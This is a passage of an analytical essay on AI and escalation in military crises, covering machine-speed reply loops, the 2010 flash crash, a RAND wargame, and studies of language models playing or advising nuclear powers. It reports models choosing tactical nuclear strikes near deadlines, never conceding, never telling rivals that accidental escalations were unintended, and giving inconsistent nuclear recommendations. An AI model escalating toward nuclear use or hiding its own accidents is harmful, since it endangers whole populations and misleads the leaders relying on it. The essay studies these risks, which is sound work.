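The evidence is still somewhat relevant to leaders, because the organisations that choose targets also prepare leaders' options. Stanley told Congress that Maven gives everyone from front-line operators to the president a shared picture of events. If staff have learned to value speed and volume, then in the first hour of a crisis a president may receive a long list of strikes that are ready to carry out and much less information about what the rival wants.

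In an open crisis, a leader who intends to wait also has trouble showing this to a rival. The rival can see aircraft being loaded and ships leaving port within hours, but not a president's decision to spend three days thinking. It has to plan for how soon those forces could strike, so it may cut its own deliberation short. Kennedy avoided this problem during his week of secrecy.

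## What happens when moves and replies come at machine speed

Some attacks arrive too quickly for anyone to approve the defence against them, so countries have had automatic air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. Paul Scharre explains in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the crew of a US Navy warship can switch its defences to a mode in which the system detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself. The crew still makes the decision to fire, but makes it once for all the missiles, before they appear.

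An AI advisor could gradually become a system that acts without an officer approving each reply. At first it recommends replies and an officer approves them one by one. If the rival's moves come faster than the officer can read them, commanders have a reason to approve whole classes of reply in advance. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026) describes systems that forecast an event and act as soon as their confidence in the forecast passes a set threshold.

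The use of machine-speed moves and replies has gone furthest in cyber and electronic warfare. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, argues that attackers in these fields will use machines to act faster than people can, so a defender who waits for a person to decide will be too late.

A government can take care over rules it approves in advance, spending months on them in peacetime, far longer than Kennedy had in 1962. But it has to write them without knowing what the crisis will be about. Scharre points out that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves without starting a war, and trust them to judge what that means at the time. Current language models can also work with vague orders, but nobody can test beforehand how a model would apply them against a rival's unfamiliar system.

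### One loop between two sides

Suppose a northern and a southern navy are watching each other in a narrow sea. A northern drone switches on its radar near a southern ship. The ship's sensors pick up the signal, and software estimates a 70% chance that the radar is guiding a weapon. The southern AI system recommends jamming the radar, or drowning its signal in radio noise. The southern government approved jamming in such cases a month ago, so the system starts jamming at once.

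The northern side's software has data only on the jamming, which has blinded a northern drone and might be the start of an attack. It has no access to the 70% estimate or to the southern government's wish to protect a single ship. Northern rules allow it to jam a wider area in return and send up more drones. Southern sensors detect the new drones, and the loop begins again. Both systems have followed their rules and served their own side, and neither has malfunctioned.

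Two governments went through a similar loop, more slowly, in November 1983. During a NATO exercise, Able Archer, forces loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft. Soviet intelligence could not tell they were dummies, and Soviet leaders readied nuclear weapons with real warheads. American intelligence saw this. According to Brookings, an American general, Leonard Perroots, realised what was happening and advised his superiors not to respond by loading real warheads. Nobody knows whether doing so would have led to war, but the exchange was slow enough for one person to understand it and recommend breaking it off.

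### Replies that grow or shrink

A simple model separates the speed of an exchange from its direction. Give the first move a strength of 1, and let each reply be *g* times as strong as the move before it. After *n* replies,

strength = *g*ⁿ

| Replies | Strength if *g* = 1.2 | Strength if *g* = 0.8 | Time at one reply per 12 hours | Time at one reply per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 2.5 days | 5 minutes |
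| 13 | 10.7 | 0.055 | 6.5 days | 13 minutes |
| 30 | 237 | 0.001 | 15 days | 30 minutes |

With *g* = 1.2, force grows about tenfold in 13 replies, which takes six and a half days at the slower pace and 13 minutes at the faster one. With *g* = 0.8, the same 13 replies reduce it to about an eighteenth. Faster replies therefore speed up both escalation and de-escalation, but they don't determine which one happens.

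Speed removes a person's chance to change *g*. Suppose officials need half an hour to notice the exchange, reach a minister and order weaker replies. If replies come every 12 hours, the order will probably go out before the next one. If they come every minute, the order arrives after 30 replies, when the force is 237 times what it was at the start.

*g* can be above 1 even if neither side wants escalation, because it is the product of how strongly a side perceives a move and how strongly it answers what it perceives. A government that always replies in kind, but overestimates each blow by 20%, has a *g* of 1.2. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues) studied a similar effect in six pairs of people who took turns pressing on each other's fingers through a motorised lever. It concluded that when such exchanges escalate, both sides are honestly reporting what they felt, and the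 escalation is a by-product of how the brain processes force. Machines may do better, since sensors don't share this quirk, but the strength of a jamming signal is much easier to measure with a sensor than the reason for it.

The two sides can also have different values of *g*. If one replies with 1.5 times the force it receives and the other with 0.6 times, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the exchange slowly dies down. One side can therefore end a loop alone if it is willing to reply weakly enough. Perroots in effect recommended a reply of zero. At machine speed, somebody would have had to write that restraint into the rules beforehand.

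The model leaves out a lot. No navy can increase its force 237 times, because it would run out of weapons first. Replies can come every minute only where the means are already in place, as with jamming, cyberattacks, or drones within range of each other. Ships still take days to arrive. *g* is also unlikely to stay constant, since the first death may matter more than the previous ten replies together. Speed might also change *g*, because a system that must answer in seconds has fewer readings to work from.

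### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets are a well-documented case of automated systems reacting to one another faster than people could follow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss and closed down 348 points (MarketWatch, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010).

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official investigation, which traced much of the crash to one large sale. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price, so it sold faster when others traded more.

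High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first to buy, but soon they were selling as well. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price of the futures fell by about 3%. Then, in 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth, so the market looked busy even though few buyers wanted to keep what they bought.

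By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders amounted to less than 1% of that morning's level. The sale of 1,100 contracts pushed the index future down 12.75 points, or roughly 1%, in about half a second, according to Duffy (2010), who testified to the Senate for the exchange's owner, CME Group. A safeguard then automatically halted trading for five seconds. During the halt, traders could enter, change and cancel orders but not complete trades, and the market reopened with an auction to set a new price. Prices steadied and began to rise. By 3:08, the futures were nearly back to their level before the drop.

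CME Group (2010) presents the halt as a protection that other markets should adopt. The company has an interest in saying that its safeguard worked, and there was no second crash without a halt for comparison. The timing does fit its claim, though. The halt interrupted the trading and let new orders collect, but five seconds was too short for it to have worked by giving people time to think.

A halt in one market did not protect the others. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but computers sent the orders to other venues, where prices kept falling. More than two minutes after the futures had stopped falling, shares in the consulting company Accenture traded for one cent (CME Group).

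Kirilenko and colleagues compared high-frequency traders' activity on 6 May with the three days before and found that its pattern did not change as prices fell during the crash. The traders' programs kept following their normal rules even though those rules no longer worked well for the market as a whole. Bart Chilton, a member of the commission that regulates futures, thought the crash had no single cause. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day, and buyers were already scarce when the big sale began (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

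### From flash crash to flash war

Scharre extended the analogy with markets in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). He uses the term "flash war" for a war that escalates out of human control through fast machine interactions. He notes that regulators have installed circuit breakers to take a stock offline when its price moves too fast, but that battlefields have no equivalent.

The biggest difference between a market and a war is that nobody can halt both sides of a war. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, points out that a stock exchange can stop every trader at once because it controls the place where they trade. If one army halts its own systems, the other can keep firing, much as orders for Accenture shares moved elsewhere.

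Markets also have ways of recovering that wars lack. A falling share price eventually attracts buyers who think it is cheap, whereas an enemy may attack a weakened army again. After the crash, trading venues cancelled many of the most extreme trades, including those at a penny, but a government cannot undo the sinking of a ship.

In other respects, the analogy makes war look more dangerous than it is. Buying and selling shares takes milliseconds and costs almost nothing, so computers can do it thousands of times a minute. Most military moves are far slower. Scharre himself thinks it may take several decades before swarms of drones fight along a whole front too fast for people to intervene. Commanders could then change the drones' general instructions but not direct each action.

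Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". According to the theory, a complex system will sooner or later fail in ways its designers did not foresee. If the system has slack, or time between one event and the next, people can usually improvise a response. In a tightly coupled system, one failure sets off another before they can respond.

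Perrow's standard example is the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, which partly melted down in 1979. Within 13 seconds of the first fault, several automatic safety systems had started and the operators had reacted. A valve had stuck open, but its indicator light had also failed, and the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open valve, making some mistakes in the meantime. They were present throughout and had the authority to intervene, but they did not know what to correct.

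Scharre adds that people vary more than machines do. Thousands of drones running the same software could all make the same mistake at the same moment, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. On the submarine B-59 in 1962, Arkhipov and Savitsky reportedly reacted differently to the same explosions, where two copies of one program with the same data might well have agreed.

### RAND's wargame

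In 2020 the research organisation RAND published a study of how AI and autonomous weapons might affect deterrence, based partly on a wargame set in East Asia. In the game, China, the United States and American allies all had large numbers of these weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives a move-by-move account of the game.

In the wargame, China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. Japan and the United States then held naval exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands and made their ships' missile defences fully autonomous. China only watched. Later, on the advice of its AI, it sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players, who saw no point in it.

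When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had yet died. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, and China replied with a large missile attack on their fleets. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory, although the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

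RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves supports a somewhat different explanation at least as well. Attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft was a low-stakes move for China because nobody died, but its rivals responded by sinking a submarine and killing its crew. People chose to sink it because they had decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable, a judgement they could have reached without machines. The one-ship blockade, the move that confused the Americans most, was slow.

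In RAND's game, Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge of decisions and sent machines into danger, while China relied more on AI for decisions and put more people at risk. RAND considered the first arrangement less likely to lead to escalation, but in the game it left Japan and the United States reacting to China. A government that keeps people in charge may therefore come under pressure to decide faster. This was one exploratory game, and different players might have acted differently.

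### What a pause means

A leader who wants to end an exchange has to make that clear to the other side. The simplest way is to stop replying, but a pause can mean restraint, indecision or preparation for something larger. If a rival that wants peace and a rival that is reloading would each pause nine times out of ten, a pause doesn't help tell them apart. The rival's other behaviour might, such as whether its aircraft go home or refuel, but this can take hours to see.

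Shorter pauses also become noticeable when an exchange moves faster. Ten minutes of silence mean nothing if replies normally come every 12 hours, but if they come every minute, ten replies are missing and the systems' rules have to cover what to do. One government might tell its systems to stand down after three quiet minutes, and another might tell its systems to expect a bigger attack. Either rule could be sensible, and a rival would have no way of knowing which one it faced.

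People already misread each other's signals without AI. The Department of Defense (2014) describes a simulated conflict in which China moved DF-31 nuclear missiles out of their bases to protect them. The American players took this as a deliberate show of resolve and sent ballistic missile submarines to sea. China then moved submarines of its own, this time as a signal, but American intelligence never noticed.

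RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Language models have since become much better at understanding what people mean, so a modern AI advisor might interpret a diplomatic note very well. But in a fast exchange it would mostly interpret radar tracks, and the most important signal might be an absence of activity.

### Was it a person or a machine?

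The experts at the Taiwan workshop could not tell whether a person or a program had chosen China's moves. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect that leaders who know a rival uses AI will assume the AI's designers intended its aggressive behaviour, even when a software fault may have caused it. If so, they would respond to a malfunction as they would to an ordered attack.

An experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, described by Chivvis and Kavanagh, suggests that the reply might even be stronger. Participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon had accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. In the model's terms, the same accident leads to a higher *g* when people blame a machine. Answering a survey is very different from ordering a strike, but the result is still a reason to doubt that leaders would dismiss a software error.

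An excuse can help both sides back down, as in the *Trent* affair, when Washington could blame its captain. A government whose drone had sunk a ship might likewise want to blame the software, perhaps truthfully. But people seem less inclined to forgive a machine than a captain, and they might suspect the government of blaming the machine to cover a deliberate attack.

A government could also give up control on purpose. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that a state might make a threat more believable by letting its rival know that an AI system would carry it out. This works only if the state can't easily stop the system, which is dangerous because the state might not be able to accept a last-minute concession in time.

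### Would leaders hand over such decisions?

Sceptics think much of this worry rests on an implausible idea of how leaders behave. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders are confident in their own judgment and would never give a machine the most important decision of their lives. A democratic leader who proposed it would probably lose office. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, and a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none that concerned nuclear decisions. Similarly, the Belfer Center expects senior American policymakers to limit the use of autonomous conventional weapons in a blockade of Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because advanced AI models are hard to understand.

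The sceptics are probably right about nuclear launch, but the usual reply is that leaders could keep that decision and still find that automation below them had left few choices. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018) open with an imagined flash war in which American and Chinese leaders themselves authorise a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. To see how this could happen, suppose a president has approved automatic defence for ships and drones. By the time aides can explain what has happened, the systems have fought for 20 minutes, two ships have sunk and the rival has lost an air base. Nobody delegated the decision to go to war, but the president must now either reply with larger weapons or accept a humiliating loss in public, and both would have been much easier to avoid 20 minutes earlier.

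AI Frontiers accepts part of this reply. It argues that AI-enabled hypersonic weapons, which fly no faster than ballistic missiles but can steer around sensors, may cut a leader's time to respond from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The leader would keep full authority over the decision but have hardly any time to make it. Johnson goes further and argues that even tools that only support decisions will be destabilising, because they replace human empathy, creativity and critical thinking. That seems too strong as a general claim. A president who has two days and uses an AI advisor to prepare can still think critically, and a president with six minutes would have struggled to do so before AI existed.

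The Iran war offers the sceptics some support. AI Frontiers describes a contest in which Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them, and one military analysis called it a "90-second war". The war lasted for months without automated systems on either side causing escalation to the nuclear level. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and people were still approving American strikes, so the war did not test how two automated systems would respond to each other.

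Smaller allies may create a harder problem than the great powers' own forces. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that no proxy war turned into a direct war between great powers during the Cold War. They credit this partly to decisions that took hours and to the loose connection between the superpowers and the forces they backed, which allowed a superpower to restrain a client or deny responsibility for it. Autonomous weapons and shorter deadlines would make both harder. If a client's drones answered an attack within a minute, its patron might not hear about the first shot until many more had been fired.

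## What AI models recommend as a deadline nears

A leader who delegates nothing to machines still has to judge the advice AI gives as time runs out. Researchers have tested commercial AI models in simulated crises, some with deadlines. The models may not have been competent or loyal, and in most of the tests they played the leader instead of advising one.

This line of work began with Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They tested five language models, each controlling all eight countries in its own runs of a simulation. On each simulated day, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear launch. The team reported in a summary for Stanford HAI, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), that all five models escalated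 in ways that were hard to predict and sometimes ended in nuclear use. The most violent model was the only one not trained with human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The study varied how the crisis began but not how much time the countries had.

### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Some games had a deadline and others did not. One power resembled the United States around 1960 and had the better nuclear forces, while the other resembled the Soviet Union and had the larger army. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games.

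On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose an action and a public statement of intent, which did not have to match the action. Both sides chose at the same time.

The actions came from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to where they had started. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military measures. The top ten ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores Payne gave them, which ran from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war, with 450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target.

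On each turn, the side whose action scored higher gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the scores, and a lead of five points ended the game.

Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
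| Games | 9 | 12 |
| Mean length in turns | 21.6 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini's wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's average action score | 78 | 200 |
| Claude's average action score | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini's average action score | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 changed far more than the other models when it had a deadline. The median of the highest level it reached in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline to 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning) with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative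 is certain strategic defeat", then chose a tactical strike and won.

Claude and Gemini behaved much the same with or without a deadline. They were already aggressive without one, and each used tactical nuclear weapons in more than three-quarters of its games over the whole tournament. The deadline brought the one restrained model up to their level, so the results don't show that deadlines make AI models in general escalate.

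The samples are also small. GPT-5.2 played four games without a deadline and eight with one, and all six of its wins came in games with a deadline. If the deadline had no effect, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. GPT-5.2 also faced Claude, the strongest player, in three of the four games without a deadline but only three of the eight with one. This difference can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.2 lost all three games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with one.

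No model made a concession in any of the 21 games. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of all actions. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and strikes.

In Payne's game, a nuclear-level choice had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming an action one to three rungs higher, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars were accidents, after it had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once, on the fourth turn of a game with a deadline. Eighteen games had at least one accident, but no model ever told its rival that a move had been unintended, although Payne's prompts raised the possibility. That kind of excuse had helped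 to settle the *Trent* affair.

### How much the deadline explains

Payne wrote deadlines into four of his seven scenarios, but those four also differed from the other three in what was at stake. He did not run any scenario both with and without a deadline. According to one briefing with a deadline, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, defeat meant the destruction of the regime, and "all options must be considered". A model might escalate after reading either of these even if it had unlimited time. The scenarios without deadlines included warnings against looking weak, but the state's survival was not at risk.

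Two observations suggest that the deadline mattered anyway. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its mineral-dispute games, even though the dispute did not threaten anyone's survival. Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, though he says little about those rounds.

The deadlines did not give the models less time to think. A model went through the same three steps on the last turn as on the first. The deadline only set when a loss became final, so the games show how choices change as a last chance approaches, but not what a model would recommend if a president needed an answer in four minutes instead of forty.

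The models also played leaders with nobody above them, and newer versions have since replaced all three. In *Shall we play a game?*, a shorter account for general readers, Payne (2026) accepts that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT", but thinks the results matter because models are starting to support human strategists' decisions.

### Turns and minutes

Deadlines in a real crisis are set in clock time, which language models can be poor at tracking. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of AI agents negotiate a job contract. When the limit was between five and nine turns, agents running GPT-5.1 reached a deal at least 98% of the time. When the limit was four to six minutes and the agents were told it only at the start, they reached a deal 4% of the time. Telling them at every turn how many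 seconds were left raised this to 32%. Their offers hardly changed, but they were much more likely to accept one.

An AI advisor that can't tell how much time is left might give the same advice ten minutes before a deadline as two days before. Showing it the remaining time is easy, but this only partly solved the problem for GPT-5.1, and results varied between models.

The negotiators were more likely to agree when they knew how much time was left, whereas deadlines in Payne's games were associated with nuclear strikes. The difference may lie in what happened when time ran out. Both negotiators would be left without a deal, so both had a reason to settle. In Payne's games, the side with more territory would win, so the side that was behind had a reason to gamble. The last weekend of October 1962 was more like the negotiation, because both leaders expected to lose a great deal if they failed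 to agree.

### Games in which models found a way out

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected nuclear escalation when they ran their own games with AI players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. In the first version, the two states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.

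The players set their own aims in both of these versions. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on Red's own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the change could be partly due to chance. Their games also differed from Payne's in two ways. Payne's scenarios told the players what they stood to win or lose, and his players chose moves from a menu, while League and Dawson's could write any move they liked. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered more.

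The freedom to write any move could matter a great deal in a crisis like the one over Cuba, because a player could propose a pledge not to invade or offer to remove some missiles quietly a few months later. Payne's players could make public statements, but their games could end only in a decisive lead, a surrender, mutual destruction or the turn limit, not in a negotiated settlement. Since every concession also meant losing territory, refusing to concede may simply have been good play.

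### Asking models for a recommendation

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tests models on a task closer to an advisor's job, recommending a course of action to a named state. Its 151 scenarios were written by specialists in international relations, with 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

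In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up 8% to 23% of each model's answers, with ERNIE the lowest and GLM the highest. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. That includes GPT-5.2, which had used them in all of Payne's games with a deadline.

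The benchmark has no deadlines, but it does test how models respond to alarming language. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some prompts saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear recommendations by only about four percentage points. DeepSeek's rose by eight and GLM's by four, and the other five models showed no significant change. Alarming language alone therefore probably doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently under Payne's deadlines. Being about to lose a long game with no turns left may have mattered more.

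Which state a model advised had a larger effect. Averaged over all eight models, nuclear options made up 31% of recommendations to North Korea and 10% of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the differences in recommendations may be appropriate.

The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Officials who asked such an advisor the same question twice might get a recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike the first time and a milder one the second. They would then need time to work out which answer to trust. Officials who asked only once would not see the inconsistency.

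No human experts answered the same questions, so these figures only compare models with one another. The listed options also did not include consulting allies, sending a private message or waiting for more information, any of which a good advisor might well suggest. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options, and the models did so in 12 of 64 answers to escalation questions. Their alternatives mostly combined options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

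### Training text, game design or the model itself

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study wargames, suspect that the cause is the text that models are trained on. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed, and discuss their doubts in private.

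League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames give this some support. The AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history in this way might also repeat Cold War strategy. But training text can't be the only cause, because League and Dawson's players had presumably read the same books when they found ways out of the first two crises.

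The design of the game matters too. Besides League and Dawson's third version, the best evidence comes from *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which partially reran Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before each move added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 and cut the average escalation score by 57%. The countries still escalated somewhat, but they no longer took nuclear actions.

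Elbaum and Panter take this as a reason not to restrict the use of language models in national security. The finding is encouraging, but if 50 words can make a model's advice less aggressive, a different 50 could presumably make it more so. Two ministries that bought the same model could therefore still get very different advice.

Some escalation may just be a normal response to a worsening situation. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models simulations written for university students on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The models' explanations were mostly about cooperation and stability, so a leader who read only the explanations might not notice how severe the actions were.

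Payne puts more weight on the models' own tendencies. In one scenario without a deadline, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, the lowest nuclear rung. Claude and Gemini played the same scenario and reached threats against cities within 16 turns. The rules were identical, so the models must account for at least part of the difference. A crisis in which both sides consult AI advisors could therefore go very differently depending on which models they use.

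Payne suggests that training with human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for violence, which it could cross when defeat looked certain. He says he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. His idea fits Rivera and colleagues' finding that the model without such training escalated the most.

The three explanations are compatible. A model could learn the logic of threats from books and a reluctance to act on it from human feedback, and a game could then reward it for overcoming that reluctance. To separate some of the causes, League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario, varying only whether it has a set goal and whether it picks from a menu. Until someone runs this experiment, governments have good reason to be careful with simulated crises like those Keay uses to map how a conflict might develop. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, goes further and argues that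 no wargame using language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit.

### Loyal advice on the last turn

An advisor can recommend more force near a deadline without being disloyal or making a mistake. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth 1 to a government, losing it is worth 0, and a nuclear war is worth −*L*. A sharp escalation makes the rival back down with probability *q* and otherwise leads to nuclear war, so on average it is worth

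*q* − (1 − *q*)*L*

Suppose *q* is 0.6 and *L* is 1, which makes a nuclear war only as bad as winning is good. Escalating is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the government is losing but still has a 30% chance of recovering later, waiting is worth 0.3, and a loyal advisor would recommend waiting. On the last turn, the government has no chance left to recover, so waiting is worth 0 and the same advisor would recommend escalating, even though its loyalty and its view of the risks haven't changed.

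The result depends heavily on *L*, the harm of a nuclear war relative to the value of winning. If *L* is 10, escalating is worth 0.6 − 4 = −3.4, and a competent advisor would recommend accepting the loss even on the last turn. With these odds, last-turn escalation makes sense only if *L* is below 1.5. Payne's rules kept *L* low. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but a game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose full nuclear war on the same turn, and a side that chose it alone could still win. GPT-5.2 may have played that game competently, but the same choices would be terrible advice for a real president.

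If the two sides can also reach a compromise worth 0.4, it is better than escalating or waiting in every case above, and a loyal advisor would recommend it before the deadline. League and Dawson's players could look for a compromise until Red's instructions ruled it out.

The government that is ahead also needs good advice as the deadline approaches, because its rival may be about to gamble. In one of Payne's games, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and misread GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won. A better advisor would have warned that a rival's past restraint is a poor guide to what it will do on the last turn, and might have suggested offering the rival a way out.

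An AI advisor might also question whether the deadline is real. In a game where the briefing warned of an imminent nuclear attack, Claude noted on the first turn that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and returned its forces to their starting positions. Such advice would be valuable to a leader facing a false deadline.

None of these experiments shows whether AI advisors would bring deadlines forward. They suggest that if a fast rival brought a deadline forward, some models would recommend more force just when leaders had the least time to question the advice. To find out how much of that effect comes from the deadline itself, researchers would have to ask a current model to advise a leader in the same crisis with and without a deadline, and include a settlement among its options. League and Dawson's proposed experiment does not vary the deadline, but adding that comparison would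 not take many more runs.

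## How people decide with fast AI advice

A leader who gets AI advice near a deadline must accept or reject it quickly. The quality of that decision depends on how time pressure affects the leader's judgment and how much the leader trusts the AI. Researchers know a fair amount about each factor separately but much less about the two together.

### What hurry does to a decision

Psychologists distinguish a time constraint, which is any deadline, from time pressure, which is the stress a deadline can cause. An AI advisor might therefore relieve the pressure on a leader by having options ready, even if the deadline doesn't move, though a large countdown on the same screen could bring the pressure back.

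*Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* summarises research finding that people under pressure use less information about each option, consider fewer alternatives and rely more on negative points. Shapiro and Gilbert's review for the Defense Department also concluded that hurried people consider fewer alternatives. A hurried leader may therefore not reach the later options on an AI advisor's list, which gives the first option an advantage.

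An AI advisor can supply more options, but people may not weigh them all. In one Air Force trial, AI tools produced ten courses of action where human staff produced three. A leader with eight minutes could spend 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each of three options, but only 48 seconds on each of ten. Most people would probably read the first few closely and skim the rest. If the advisor listed three kinds of air strike first and a private message to the rival seventh, the longer list might not help much.

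People often choose differently when someone describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, which psychologists call a framing effect. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* reports experiments in which hurry made this effect stronger. Hurried people became more cautious when they read about gains and more willing to gamble when they read about losses. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at less of the information.

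Suppose a government has 100 aircraft at a threatened base. It can move 40 to safety for certain, or attack first, with a 40% chance of saving all 100 and a 60% chance of saving none. An advisor could accurately describe the first option as saving 40 aircraft or as losing 60. A hurried leader who reads about losing 60 is more likely to choose the attack than one who reads about saving 40. A good advisor could give both descriptions, which would take only a few more seconds to read.

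Time pressure doesn't always make people reckless. *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions* describes earlier results on risk-taking as mixed. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* cites experiments in which hurried people and monkeys were more drawn to uncertain options, but adds that researchers disagree about the general pattern. Much of this work uses small sums of money, so it offers little evidence about the risks a president would take when war is at stake.

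### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice in favour of their own judgment despite evidence that the system is reliable.

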